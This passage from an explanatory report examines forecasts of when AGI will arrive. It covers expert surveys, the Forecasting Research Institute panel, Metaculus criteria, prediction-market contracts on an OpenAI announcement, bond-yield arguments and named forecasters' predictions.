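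HLMI is a higher bar than most definitions of AGI because "every task" includes physical work. A system that beat people at all desk work but couldn't mend a roof would not count. A respondent could therefore expect AGI, as OpenAI's Charter defines it, many years before HLMI without contradicting themselves.

Other respondents forecast the full automation of labour, when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The table gives the year in which the combined forecast probability of each event reached 50%.

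| Answers collected | Respondents | HLMI | Full automation of labour | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The 2016 figures come from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which put full automation 122 years away and reported a response rate of 21%. The latest figures appear in Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), which gives the 2022 survey's date for HLMI as 2059 instead of 2060. For the latest round, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%. It analysed 1,580 replies after removing people it had invited by mistake.

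In 2016, experts expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in 45 years. That estimate fell to 38 years in 2022, 24 in 2023 and 18 by the end of 2024. The largest change came between 2022 and 2023, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. In about a year, the forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier and the date for full automation moved 48 years earlier. Such large changes after one year's news suggest that the earlier estimates rested on little evidence.

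It is also odd that the dates keep moving in the same direction. If forecasters are using all the evidence they have, new evidence should move their dates earlier about as often as later. Someone who can predict that next year's survey will give an earlier date should already be giving an earlier date. Three revisions, one of them tiny, are too few to prove that researchers react too slowly, but they suggest it.

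Researchers also see some chance of HLMI before 2030. In 2023 the combined forecast gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. A straight line between those points gives about 15% by the end of 2029. If the 2024 forecast has a similar shape, its figure would be only a few points higher. The 2023 forecast for full automation didn't reach 10% until 2037.

### Why tasks and occupations get different dates

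In all four surveys, researchers predicted that full automation would arrive at least 56 years after HLMI. Yet if machines can do every task, they can presumably do every task within every occupation, so full automation should arrive no later than HLMI. AI Impacts randomly assigned the two questions to different people, so differences between the groups are unlikely to explain a gap that appeared in every survey.

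According to Portfolio, the researchers behind the 2024 survey don't know why the gap is so large, though they think differences in definition and in the way the questions are put may contribute. Several such differences are visible:

- The HLMI question tells respondents to assume that science continues undisrupted, while the question on occupations doesn't. This could explain a few years. To explain 56, respondents would have to think a lasting collapse of research quite likely.
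- Before they reach full automation, respondents to the question on occupations give dates for several particular jobs. Someone who has just thought about surgeons may find it harder to imagine machines doing everything.
- "Task" may suggest something short and self-contained, like an item on a benchmark. An occupation also involves deciding what needs doing, dealing with colleagues and taking responsibility for mistakes. On this reading HLMI is the easier event, despite its definition.

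The third explanation fits the results on computer use, where agents pass most checkpoints in an office task but still fail to complete it. If it is right, the later dates are more informative about replacing workers and the earlier ones about test scores. But no experiment has distinguished between the three explanations, and all of them may be true.

Answers to another question also suggest that respondents don't keep the definition of HLMI in mind. AI Impacts asked how likely AI was to be vastly better than humans within two years of HLMI, and the typical answer was 10%. thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, calls this absurd, because machines that do everything better and more cheaply than people are already vastly better. "Vastly" leaves some room for disagreement, since a machine could be only slightly better at everything. Still, many respondents seem to have pictured something closer to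 a capable human than the definition allows.

Forecasts also depend on whether people are asked for a year or a probability. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) asked half of its respondents for years, such as the year by which HLMI has a 50% chance of arriving, and the other half for probabilities, such as the chance that it arrives within 20 years. The two sets of answers should agree, but people asked for a probability imply later dates. In the 2016 survey, those asked for the 50% year gave a median of 40 years, while those asked for the chance within 40 years gave a median of only 30%. Asking for a year may encourage people to assume the event will happen and think only about when.

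AI Impacts calculates its headline dates by fitting a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaging the curves from both forms of the question. The published year therefore depends partly on the mix of the two forms, and would have been later if everyone had given probabilities.

AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* combines the questions on tasks (HLMI) and occupations (full automation) and advises against reducing the results to one year. It summarises the forecast as a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. That is much more cautious than the published 2023 forecast for HLMI alone, which was 50% by 2047. The published forecast for full automation was only about 15% by then, so averaging the two would give about a third. Some of the difference must therefore also come from a different way of combining individual answers.

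The choice between the two questions affects the forecast for 2030 less than it affects the median date. Answers to one imply a chance of around 15% by 2030, and answers to the other imply a chance below 10%. Readers who see only the median dates, 2042 and 2098, would think the surveys disagreed much more about this decade than they do.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

A panel can avoid some of these problems by questioning the same people repeatedly and giving them a more precise definition. The Forecasting Research Institute has done this since 2025 with its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The panel includes AI scientists, people from industry, economists and policy researchers. It also includes about 60 superforecasters, whose predictions were very accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments, and a larger group from the general public.

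The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on the round that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Its definition of AGI has several conditions:

- The system is commercially available.
- In every occupation that is mainly non-physical, in all sectors, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile.
- It does so on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that occupation.
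- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The institute fixed the human standard at 2025 performance, so the target won't move if professionals get better by using AI. The word "every" makes the definition strict. A system that surpassed the best lawyers, accountants and programmers would not qualify if it was still mediocre at, say, psychotherapy. A model used only inside a company would not qualify either, however capable it was.

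The panel's median expert gave an 80% chance that more than half of the panelists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The dates assume that AGI arrives this century, so 2050 is not the year by which experts think AGI has an even chance. Multiplying each conditional figure by 80% gives a rough overall forecast:

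| By the end of | Chance if AGI arrives before 2100 | Rough overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057 or 2058. Superforecasters similarly come out at about 40% by 2047.

This calculation is only approximate, because multiplying the median answers to two questions doesn't always give the median of the experts' overall forecasts. Suppose three experts give AGI a 100%, 80% and 20% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does, a 30%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving by 2050. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the experts' overall forecasts for 2050 are 30%, 40% and 18%, with a median of 30%. The institute could calculate the correct figure from each respondent's answers.

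The survey published no probability for 2030. Spreading the 25% evenly over the years from the survey to the end of 2039 puts about 7% of it before 2030, or a little over 5% overall. The true figure could easily be half or twice that, since the experts may have placed more of their probability early or late in the period. Even at 10%, it would be far below the forecasts of people who expect AGI this decade.

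### Forecasting what a panel will say

Experts on this panel forecast whether most of their fellow panelists will *agree* that AGI exists, which is slightly different from forecasting AGI. This wording specifies who decides whether AGI has arrived, which most AGI forecasts don't do. It also gives panelists a reason to name a later date, because people who dislike the label or doubt the evidence may not agree until years after a system has met the conditions.

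In its 2025 LEAP survey, the Forecasting Research Institute described slow, moderate and rapid progress up to the end of 2030 and asked what percentage of panelists would eventually choose each description as the best match. It first reported the answers as the probabilities of the scenarios themselves. The blogger titotal criticised this in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, and the institute corrected its report. According to the discussion under the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the corrected version states that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

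An expert might answer 23% because they think there is a 23% chance of progress so fast that everyone on the panel chooses "rapid". Another might give the same answer because they are certain that progress will be moderate and that 23% of the panel will misjudge it as rapid. The 23% therefore can't stand in for the missing probability of AGI by 2030.

The scenario descriptions also caused a problem. Even the slow scenario included household robots that could make coffee and unload a dishwasher in some homes, although slowly and with occasional human help. Panelists who expected less than that had to choose "slow" anyway, along with people who expected a good deal more.

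The panel also rated AI's likely effect on society by 2040, which doesn't require a definition of AGI. It used the statistician Nate Silver's scale, which puts electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. On average, experts gave a 24% chance to level 9 and 11% to level 10, for a total chance of 35% that AI will matter at least as much as agriculture. But the same panel's answers imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2039.

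Part of this difference arises because the 35% is an average, which a few very high answers can raise, while the 20% comes from medians. But the two figures can also be consistent, since AI could transform the economy and still not meet the panel's definition of AGI because it falls short in a few occupations. The panel's late date for AGI therefore doesn't imply that AI will have little effect over the decade.

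### Whether scaling will be enough

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) ran a survey for its 2025 report on the future of AI research. Of the 475 respondents, most of them academics, 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

The question gave no deadline, so this figure does not show that three-quarters of researchers think AGI is far off, though sceptics often quote it that way. A researcher who thinks AGI needs a way to learn continually, and expects someone to find one in 2027, would answer "unlikely" and still expect AGI before 2030. Someone else might think that scaling will work but take 40 years. The answers also depend on what respondents counted as current approaches. Reinforcement learning on reasoning was new in early 2025, and some respondents may have seen it as a continuation of scaling and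 others as a new idea.

The result counts against the argument that scaled-up multimodal models will reach AGI without a new idea. But it reflects the respondents' opinions, which they gave well before the models of 2026 appeared.

A later poll shows how loosely views about method and timing can be connected. Between 1 and 9 October 2026, the online publication Cybernews questioned 103 researchers who had published or contributed to papers on AI, including preprints. It defined AGI as a system able to do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including ones it wasn't originally trained for. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) gives the results:

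| View | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| AGI already exists | 22.3% |
| It could arrive within two years | 24.3% |
| It will take three to five years | 19.4% |
| It is impossible | 3.9% |

On this definition, 47% thought AGI existed or could arrive by October 2028, and 66% thought the same of October 2031. Yet 52.4% said AGI requires a fundamental breakthrough, while 19.4% considered current methods sufficient and 26.2% thought they might be.

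Since 66% and 52.4% add up to more than 100%, at least 18% of respondents must have given both answers. Some presumably expect the breakthrough soon. Others may have said both that AGI exists and that it needs a breakthrough, which is hard to explain unless they thought the breakthrough had already happened.

The poll is too small to be strong evidence. With 103 respondents, chance alone could move the 22.3% by about eight points in either direction, and people with strong views may have been more likely to take part. Its percentages are also shares of respondents, not probabilities. If 47% expect AGI by a certain date, each of them might be only 60% sure. Still, the difference from the other surveys is too large for chance to explain. The lower threshold probably explains much of it, and Cybernews ran the poll only weeks after Huang and Brockman said AGI was here.

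### Who answers

Different kinds of researchers give different dates. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran an influential early survey in 2012 and 2013. Their paper, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), reported median estimates of a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by about 2040–2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. The 50% date is close to the latest one from AI Impacts, although deep learning had barely begun to spread at the time of the earlier survey.

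The sample may be much of the reason. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) points out that 72 of the 170 respondents came from a conference on AGI, a specialised field whose members had chosen to work on building it. They were also the group keenest to fill in the survey. Only 29 respondents were among the hundred most-cited authors in AI. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) notes that the AGI groups gave the earliest dates.

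AI Impacts avoids that bias by inviting everyone who published at the chosen venues, but not everyone replies. Suppose one researcher in six is an AGI enthusiast, and 20% of enthusiasts reply, compared with 8% of everyone else. The overall response rate is then 10%, the same as in the 2024 survey, but enthusiasts make up a third of the sample. When AI Impacts checked its 2023 respondents for participation bias, it found that most groups had responded at similar rates. This is reassuring about the groups it could compare, but the opinions of people who didn't reply are still unknown.

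The survey is also biased in the other direction. AI Impacts draws its list from venues where the leading AI companies publish less than they used to, and Portfolio reports that the researchers who run the survey think it probably underrepresents people at those companies. Such people tend to expect AGI sooner. Including more of them would make the survey better informed, because they have seen unreleased models, but many of them also own shares whose value depends on AGI.

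### Does building AI make someone good at forecasting it?

The 2023 paper cautions that its respondents are experts in AI, not in forecasting. A researcher who designs better training methods knows a great deal about what works today, but may have no special knowledge of the other things that affect when AGI arrives, such as investment, chip production, regulation and how quickly other people have new ideas.

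The Forecasting Research Institute's panel asks experts and superforecasters the same questions, which allows a rough test of whether inside knowledge of AI changes the forecasts. The two groups' dates for AGI were three years apart, and their ratings of AI's effect by 2040 were nearly identical. Superforecasters had started with lower ratings in 2025 and raised them about twice as much as experts did over the following nine months. Inside knowledge seems to make very little difference, at least when both groups can read the same news. Their agreement doesn't show that either group is right, since they may share the same mistakes.

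A panel's median hides both the disagreement between experts and each expert's own uncertainty, so it does not represent a consensus. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that each accounted for about half of the variation in experts' forecasts.

### Old answers and fast benchmarks

Researchers answered the latest AI Impacts survey in December 2024, but the results came out 21 months later, in September 2026. At one doubling every four months, METR's time horizon would have doubled about five times in that time. The respondents had not seen GPT-5 or any of the later models that prompted claims of AGI. Newspapers that presented the 2042 forecast as researchers' current view were reporting opinions that were almost two years old.

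*Forecasting AI Progress* was published in 2022 but reported answers from late 2019, when researchers gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060. The team also resurveyed some people who had answered the 2016 survey. Their combined date had moved from 2062 to 2076, though the group was too small for the change to be statistically significant. Researchers in the 2019 survey also expected several near-term milestones sooner than before. So a person can come to expect faster progress over the next few years without expecting human-level AI any sooner.

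The Forecasting Research Institute's panel publishes much faster, but its 2026 report on an earlier round, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, acknowledged that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. When the panel's spring 2026 survey opened, METR's time horizon at 80% success stood at 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which means a doubling about every seven months, and gave a 50% chance of eight hours by 2030. Going from 3.4 hours to eight takes only about 1.2 doublings, so the experts were expecting progress to slow, starting in 2027, to one doubling every two and a half to three years.

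METR's result of just over three hours for Claude Mythos Preview came out before the survey closed. A slowdown like the one Toby Ord expects is still possible, but for the experts' forecast to be right, it had to be severe and begin almost immediately.

A panel can underestimate AI's progress on benchmarks and still be right about AGI, because AI agents do worse on real work than on benchmarks. But the two forecasts are connected, since experts who thought AI would only just manage eight-hour software tasks by 2030 could hardly have given AGI much chance before then. If AI reaches that level years early, one of the main reasons for the panel's low implied probability of AGI by 2030 will no longer hold.

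## Forecasting platforms, prediction markets and asset prices

Forecasting platforms let people revise their answers whenever news arrives, whereas surveys go out of date between rounds. On Metaculus, the best-known platform for AGI, forecasters compete for points rather than money, and the site combines their answers. On 26 October 2026, its median date was 3 September 2027 for the "first weakly general AI system" and 8 November 2030 for the "first general AI system". Spreading the probability evenly between the published dates gives roughly a 75% chance of the weaker system before 2030 and a 42% chance of the stronger one.

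Both figures are much higher than the surveys imply. But each question is based on a list of tests its author chose in 2020, and several of those tests are now outdated.

### The "weakly general" system

Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, opened the weaker question in January 2020. It had a grander name in its original form, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*. According to that text, a typical college-educated person could easily meet all four conditions:

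- Reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a contest for programs that converse by text.
- Score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge. Its questions turn on what a pronoun refers to, as in "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big".
- Match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college admission exam, working from images of the pages. The training data may include fewer than ten SAT exams.
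- Learn the 1984 video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and ordinary controls, and explore all 24 rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

One "unified" system has to do all this, so four separate programs behind one menu would not qualify. The system should be able, for example, to explain its reasoning on an exam problem or name the objects it sees during the game.

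In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton business school, claimed that AI had met every condition except the game. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports that he credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd questions and GPT-4 with the SAT. The question requires a single system to meet every condition, so three different models can't satisfy it. Newer models can presumably do what all three did, but some of the claims are also doubtful. GPT-3 scored only about 78% on Winogrande, the harder set of Winograd questions that Metaculus gives as an example. Nobody outside a company can check how many SAT exams its training data contained, and models that learn from most of the public web have probably seen more than the nine that the question allows.

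The Turing test has a different problem, because its standard is a medal that nobody can now win. The Loebner organisers last held their contest in 2019. Metaculus resolved a separate question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021), as "ambiguous" about a month after it opened. GPT-4.5 passed a test with five-minute conversations, but whether that is equivalent to winning the medal is a matter of opinion. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that the Turing test is the hardest of the four conditions because it is the only adversarial one. A judge who knows how language models behave can choose questions that expose their habits, whereas an exam's questions are fixed in advance.

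Other people think *Montezuma's Revenge* is harder. On the play-money betting site Manifold, one trader bet no on *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* because of the game and the "unified" requirement. A player of the game has to make a long series of correct moves before earning any points, so learning by trial and error is slow. Specialised programs learned to play it well years ago, but with far more practice than the question allows.

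GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that a current model might manage the game with the right setup. Companies have little reason to try, since few customers care about a game from 1984, so the question may remain open simply because nobody has run the test. Under the original rules, a "confident credible statement" by the developers that an existing system could meet the conditions would be enough without a full demonstration. The question's author and two AI experts would settle any dispute by majority vote.

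### The "general" system

The stronger question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), opened in August 2020. It requires a single system to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test in which both sides can send text, images and sound files. Given suitable motors and grippers and instructions written for people, the system must also assemble a detailed 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari racing car, or something equivalent. "At least some humans" must be able to meet these criteria. Manifold's question of the same name copies them.

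The remaining conditions are scores on benchmarks from around 2020. The system must average at least 90% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and score at least 75% in every subject. Its first answer must also be fully correct on at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a set of programming tasks.

Leading models passed the 90% average on MMLU some time ago. The minimum for each subject is harder to meet because some questions contain errors. In 2024, researchers checked a sample of the virology questions and found errors in more than half. Even a system that knew virology perfectly would lose marks wherever the answer key is wrong.

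| Question | Condition | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly general | Turing test at the Loebner silver standard | Contest defunct; shorter tests passed |
| Weakly general | 90% on Winograd questions | Probably within reach of current models; obsolete test |
| Weakly general | SAT mathematics from images | Ability shown; limit on training data can't be checked |
| Weakly general | *Montezuma's Revenge* | No accepted demonstration |
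| General | Two-hour Turing test with images and sound | No accepted demonstration |
| General | Assembly of the model car | No accepted demonstration |
| General | MMLU, 90% on average and 75% in each subject | Average passed; subject minimum doubtful; obsolete test |
| General | 90% on APPS interview problems | Obsolete test that companies rarely report |

The robot requirement probably explains much of the gap between the two medians. In October 2025 Metaculus forecasters expected an AI to pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test in May 2029 and the general system to arrive in June 2033. The comparison is rough, because only 175 people answered the Turing test question and about 1,800 answered the one about the general system. Still, a forecaster who leaves physical work out of AGI should expect it earlier than the stronger question's median.

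### How the medians moved

Sarma and colleagues report that estimates based on criteria like these fell from about 50 years away to about five. TechBullion (2026) dates the 50-year estimate to 2020. The five-year figure slightly overstates the fall, since the stronger question's median in autumn 2025 was nearly eight years away. The table gives the median dates, with the period covering the middle half of the probability in brackets where available.

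| Date of the forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | April 2027 (January 2026 – June 2030) | July 2032 (November 2027 – December 2041) |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 (October 2028 – June 2045) |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |
| October 2026 | September 2027 (September 2026 – November 2029) | November 2030 (March 2028 – October 2036) |

Between August 2025 and July 2026, the median forecast for the weaker question moved 16 months further into the future, although AI improved greatly. This could happen without forecasters becoming more pessimistic about AI. In August 2025 they gave a 25% chance that the system would arrive by 9 January 2026. By July 2026, no system had met the conditions, so forecasters had to move the probability they had given to past dates onto later ones.

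If the forecasters' probability was spread evenly between the dates they gave, about 36% of it was on dates that had passed by 26 July 2026, and the midpoint of the rest is in mid-2029. The median in July was earlier, August 2028, so the passage of time alone could explain the whole delay, and better AI may have kept it from being longer. The Metaculus median had moved later before this, too. It was 18 October 2025 when someone opened the Manifold market on weak AGI by the end of 2025.

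The medians then moved earlier, by almost a year for the weaker question and about two years for the stronger one. Astra's release between the July and October readings is a likely cause, though September's mathematical results may also have contributed. The October figures predate the many forecast revisions that followed METR's report on Anthropic, which thezvi describes.

In October, forecasters gave a 25% chance that the weakly general system would arrive by 23 September 2026, a date already more than a month in the past. Some of this probability may come from people who hadn't updated their answers. But the original rules backdate the event to the day the successful system was first publicly described, so a forecaster could also reasonably think that Astra already qualifies and that the judges will say so later.

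### Contracts on an announcement

People on the exchanges Kalshi and Polymarket trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Traders usually read a price of 44 cents as a 44% chance. The main contracts on AGI concern OpenAI. In April 2026, Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, a trading page for the Kalshi contract, showed a 15% chance before 2027, 26% before 2028 and 44% before 2030. TechBullion reports that the chance before 2030 was 40% in January.

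The contract's title is misleading. Under its rules, it pays out if OpenAI announces that it has attained AGI by the deadline, and OpenAI is the only source that counts. Buyers would lose if Google built an undisputed AGI in 2028 and OpenAI didn't, or if OpenAI had AGI but didn't announce it. They would win if OpenAI announced that an ordinary chatbot was AGI.

The price therefore depends on both the chance that OpenAI builds AGI and the chance that it claims to have done so, whether or not the claim is true. Suppose a trader thinks OpenAI has a 60% chance of building AGI by the deadline, a 70% chance of announcing it if it does, and a 5% chance of claiming it falsely if it doesn't. The chance of an announcement is then 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 44%. A more sceptical trader might put the chance of AGI at 30% and the chance of a false claim at 33%, while keeping the 70% for a true announcement.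 That gives 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.33, also about 44%. The two traders would therefore have no reason to trade with each other, even though one thinks AGI is twice as likely as the other does.

News about contracts or marketing can also move the price without any change in the technology. Until April 2026, an announcement of AGI would have affected what OpenAI owed Microsoft. Several reports say this is no longer the case. If they are right, an announcement would cost OpenAI less and should be more likely.

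At Astra's launch, Greg Brockman said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but the company made no formal claim. Under Polymarket's rules, as copied by Struct, a site that tracks its trades, an announcement can come from OpenAI "or an official representative of the company", and a consensus of credible reporting can serve as evidence. Brockman is plainly an official representative, but it is unclear whether a statement of personal belief counts as an announcement. Two traders who agreed about everything Astra could do might still have bet on opposite sides because they read that wording differently.

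### Thin trading and distant payouts

Market prices are informative when people with good information can make enough money by correcting mistakes to be worth the effort. By June 2026, 504 traders had traded a total of $78,000 on the Polymarket contract on an OpenAI announcement before 2027, or about $155 each. The money available to trade against was $9,139, so one person with a few thousand dollars could have moved the price noticeably. On the same exchange, traders had put $3.15 million into a contract on whether Nvidia would be the world's largest company at the end of the month. The Information reported that bets on the release of a single OpenAI model had reached nearly $10 million, so people who trade on AI seem to prefer questions that pay out soon.

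Another weakness of contracts with distant deadlines is that money in them can't earn interest elsewhere. If a trader could get a safe 4% a year, a guaranteed dollar from a contract paying at the end of 2029 was worth about 86 cents in April 2026. A trader who thought an announcement had a 50% chance would then pay at most 43 cents for "yes" and 43 cents for "no". Buying "no" at 43 cents is the same as selling "yes" at 57, so this trader wouldn't trade at a "yes" price between 43 and 57 cents. The Kalshi price of 44 cents falls just inside this range.

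The distortion is greatest for unlikely events. A trader who gives an event a 5% chance values the "no" side at about 82 cents, so has no reason to push the "yes" price below 18 cents. A price of 15 cents on a distant deadline could therefore reflect a widely shared belief that the chance is about 5%. Some exchanges reduce the distortion by paying interest on money in open positions, and it is small for contracts that end within a few months.

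Metaculus and Manifold don't tie up real money in this way, but their users have less to lose by being careless. According to The Information, Manifold's traders gave even odds that AGI would arrive before or after 2036.

### What interest rates would look like

The bond market is thousands of times larger than any of these exchanges, and mistakes there are expensive. In 2023 the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argued in *AGI and the EMH* that bond investors did not expect transformative AI soon, because if they did, real interest rates (rates after inflation) should already be high. EMH stands for the efficient-market hypothesis, the idea that prices already reflect what investors know.

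The argument covers both good and bad outcomes. If people expect AI to make them much richer in ten years, they have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow. If they expect AI to kill everyone, saving is pointless. In both cases fewer people want to lend, so borrowers have to offer more. A simplified version of the standard formula is:

r = ρ + σg + δ

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, g is the expected growth of consumption, σ is how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people consume more, and δ is the yearly risk of extinction. With ρ at 1%, σ at 1, growth of 2% and no extinction risk, the rate is 3%. If growth rose to 30% a year, a common threshold for transformative AI, the rate would be 31%. With 2% growth and a 5% yearly risk of extinction, it would be 8%.

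When Chow and his co-authors wrote, 30-year inflation-protected US government bonds paid about 1.5% a year. Across countries, they found that long-term real rates tended to be higher where people expected faster growth, which supports the formula. They preferred bonds to shares as evidence because AI could raise or lower share prices. Faster growth raises profits, but higher interest rates reduce what future profits are worth today, and extinction would eliminate those profits.

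The argument is strong against the view that investors are confident of transformative AI, but weaker against the view that they give it a moderate probability, because a bond's price averages over all the futures that investors consider possible. Suppose they see a 20% chance that AI will soon either kill everyone or make everyone so rich that a dollar in 30 years has no value to them. A 30-year bond would then lose at most 20% of its price, which adds only about 0.7 percentage points to its annual interest rate. A 50% chance would add at most 2.3 points, however fast the economy grew.

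These are upper limits, and AGI might have a milder effect. The 35 Metaculus forecasters who answered a question about growth five years after AGI gave a median of 7.4% a year. If that rate began in five years, a 20% chance of it would add about half a point to long-term rates. Government borrowing, inflation fears and central banks regularly move them by that much. The real rate on 30-year bonds was about a point higher in 2025 than in early 2023, and nobody can tell from the rate alone whether AI contributed.

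In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi tried to isolate the effect of AI by looking at how US bond yields moved around major model releases in 2023 and 2024. If each release had persuaded investors that transformative AI was closer, long-term yields should have risen. On average they fell for ordinary government bonds, inflation-protected government bonds and corporate bonds, and they stayed lower for weeks. The movements were large and mostly affected long-term bonds.

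In the formula, a fall in yields means that investors came to expect slower growth in consumption or thought an extreme outcome less likely. Andrews and Farboodi can't tell which extreme, since less fear of extinction and less hope of abundance both lower the rate. The fall also doesn't show that investors thought AGI was far off, because they may have expected an even better model and been disappointed. There were few major releases in two years, and other economic news may explain much of the movement when yields stay low for weeks.

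Investors who expect AGI can profit from a bet on higher interest rates before it arrives, as soon as other investors come to expect it too. This weakens the objection that they may see no point in betting because their winnings would arrive when everyone is rich or dead. A better objection is that people who fear losing their jobs could save more while they still earn wages, which would push rates down. Metaculus forecasters expect only 39.7% of the US population to have jobs five years after AGI, compared with about 60% today, though just 28 people answered.

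Investors didn't seem to react when Jensen Huang declared in September 2026 that AGI had arrived. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, set out to explain why. This apparent lack of reaction is weak evidence against AGI. Astra had been out for three days when Huang posted, so he told investors nothing new about what it could do. US markets were also closed the following Monday for a public holiday, leaving one day of trading before Roytburg's article appeared.

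Investment in AI companies shows that investors expect AI to be very profitable, which seems to support the opposite view. Sarma and colleagues treat such investment as a real signal because investors lose money if they are wrong. But the owners of a data centre don't need to believe in AGI by 2030, because the centre can pay for itself by running systems that write software and answer customers.

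### AI systems as forecasters

On 5 September 2026 an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times. The contest had hundreds of entrants, who forecast such things as the price of oil and whether an American state or EU country would restrict data centres. Jeffrey Liang, a Texan working alone, built the winner in less than 150 hours and beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them. An analysis by the Forecasting Research Institute in July suggested that AI systems had matched superforecasters on the institute's own set of questions.

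Success in the Cup may not show that an AI system can predict when AGI will arrive, because the Cup's questions all resolve within about four months and forecasting accuracy falls as the time horizon lengthens. Barbara Mellers and colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days ahead. The end of 2029 is more than 1,100 days from late 2026. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI startup Mantic, thinks people still forecast better than AI over periods of years, though good AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for a rigorous test.

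Short-term questions also let developers learn from mistakes. They can give a system only the information available before a past event, compare its forecast with what happened, change its instructions and try again. They can't do this for the arrival of AGI, because it hasn't happened yet. Both Metaculus questions have been open since 2020 and remain unresolved, and Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

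AI progress may also be a subject where good forecasting habits mislead. Superforecasters usually start from how often similar events have happened and adjust slightly. Astral Codex Ten suggests that this works worse for AI than reasoning from a big idea such as scaling laws, although that kind of reasoning normally produces poor forecasts. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year. Six of these famous mathematical problems were still unsolved, each with a $1 million prize. By the end of November, AI systems had produced proposed proofs for two of them, the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis.

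Even a good forecaster should expect some of the events they rate at 5% to happen. Different AI abilities also tend to improve together, so years of underestimates may reflect one repeated mistake, which might not continue. According to the blog, experts at the Forecasting Research Institute said that asking an AI forecaster to assume rapid progress doesn't help much, because it raises its estimates on every question about AI without working out what rapid progress would imply.

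## Predictions by named people, and how earlier forecasts turned out

The AGI forecasts that reach most readers come from individuals rather than surveys or markets. Individual forecasts are easier to check against the past because the same person has usually given earlier dates. The table lists some of the best-known forecasts and what each forecaster meant.

| Forecaster | When | Forecast | What it refers to |
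|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | February 2026 | As early as 2028 | "Superintelligence"; no test |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Reported in May 2026 | Not much later than 2027 | AI "better than humans at almost everything" |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | May 2026 | 2029 or 2030 | The full range of human cognitive abilities; no test |
| Elon Musk, xAI | 2024 | 2025 or 2026 | AI "smarter than the smartest human" |
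| Elon Musk, xAI | January 2026 | End of 2026 | AI smarter than any one human |
| Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI | October 2025 | About a decade | AI agents that actually work; no test |
| Gary Marcus, cognitive scientist | Forecast for 2026 | Not in 2026 or 2027 | No definition with the forecast |
| Yann LeCun, formerly of Meta | 2024 | Several years to a decade, possibly much longer | Human-level AI; no test |
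| *State of AI Report* | October 2026 | 2027 | No definition |

NDTV reported Hassabis's forecast, Altman's and Amodei's earlier ones, and Musk's from 2024. None of the forecasts in the table includes a probability. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027* tried to infer the probability Anthropic had in mind and found that some of the company's wording, such as "we expect", suggested more than 50%. It also predicted that events would clearly prove Anthropic's forecast false by mid-2027.

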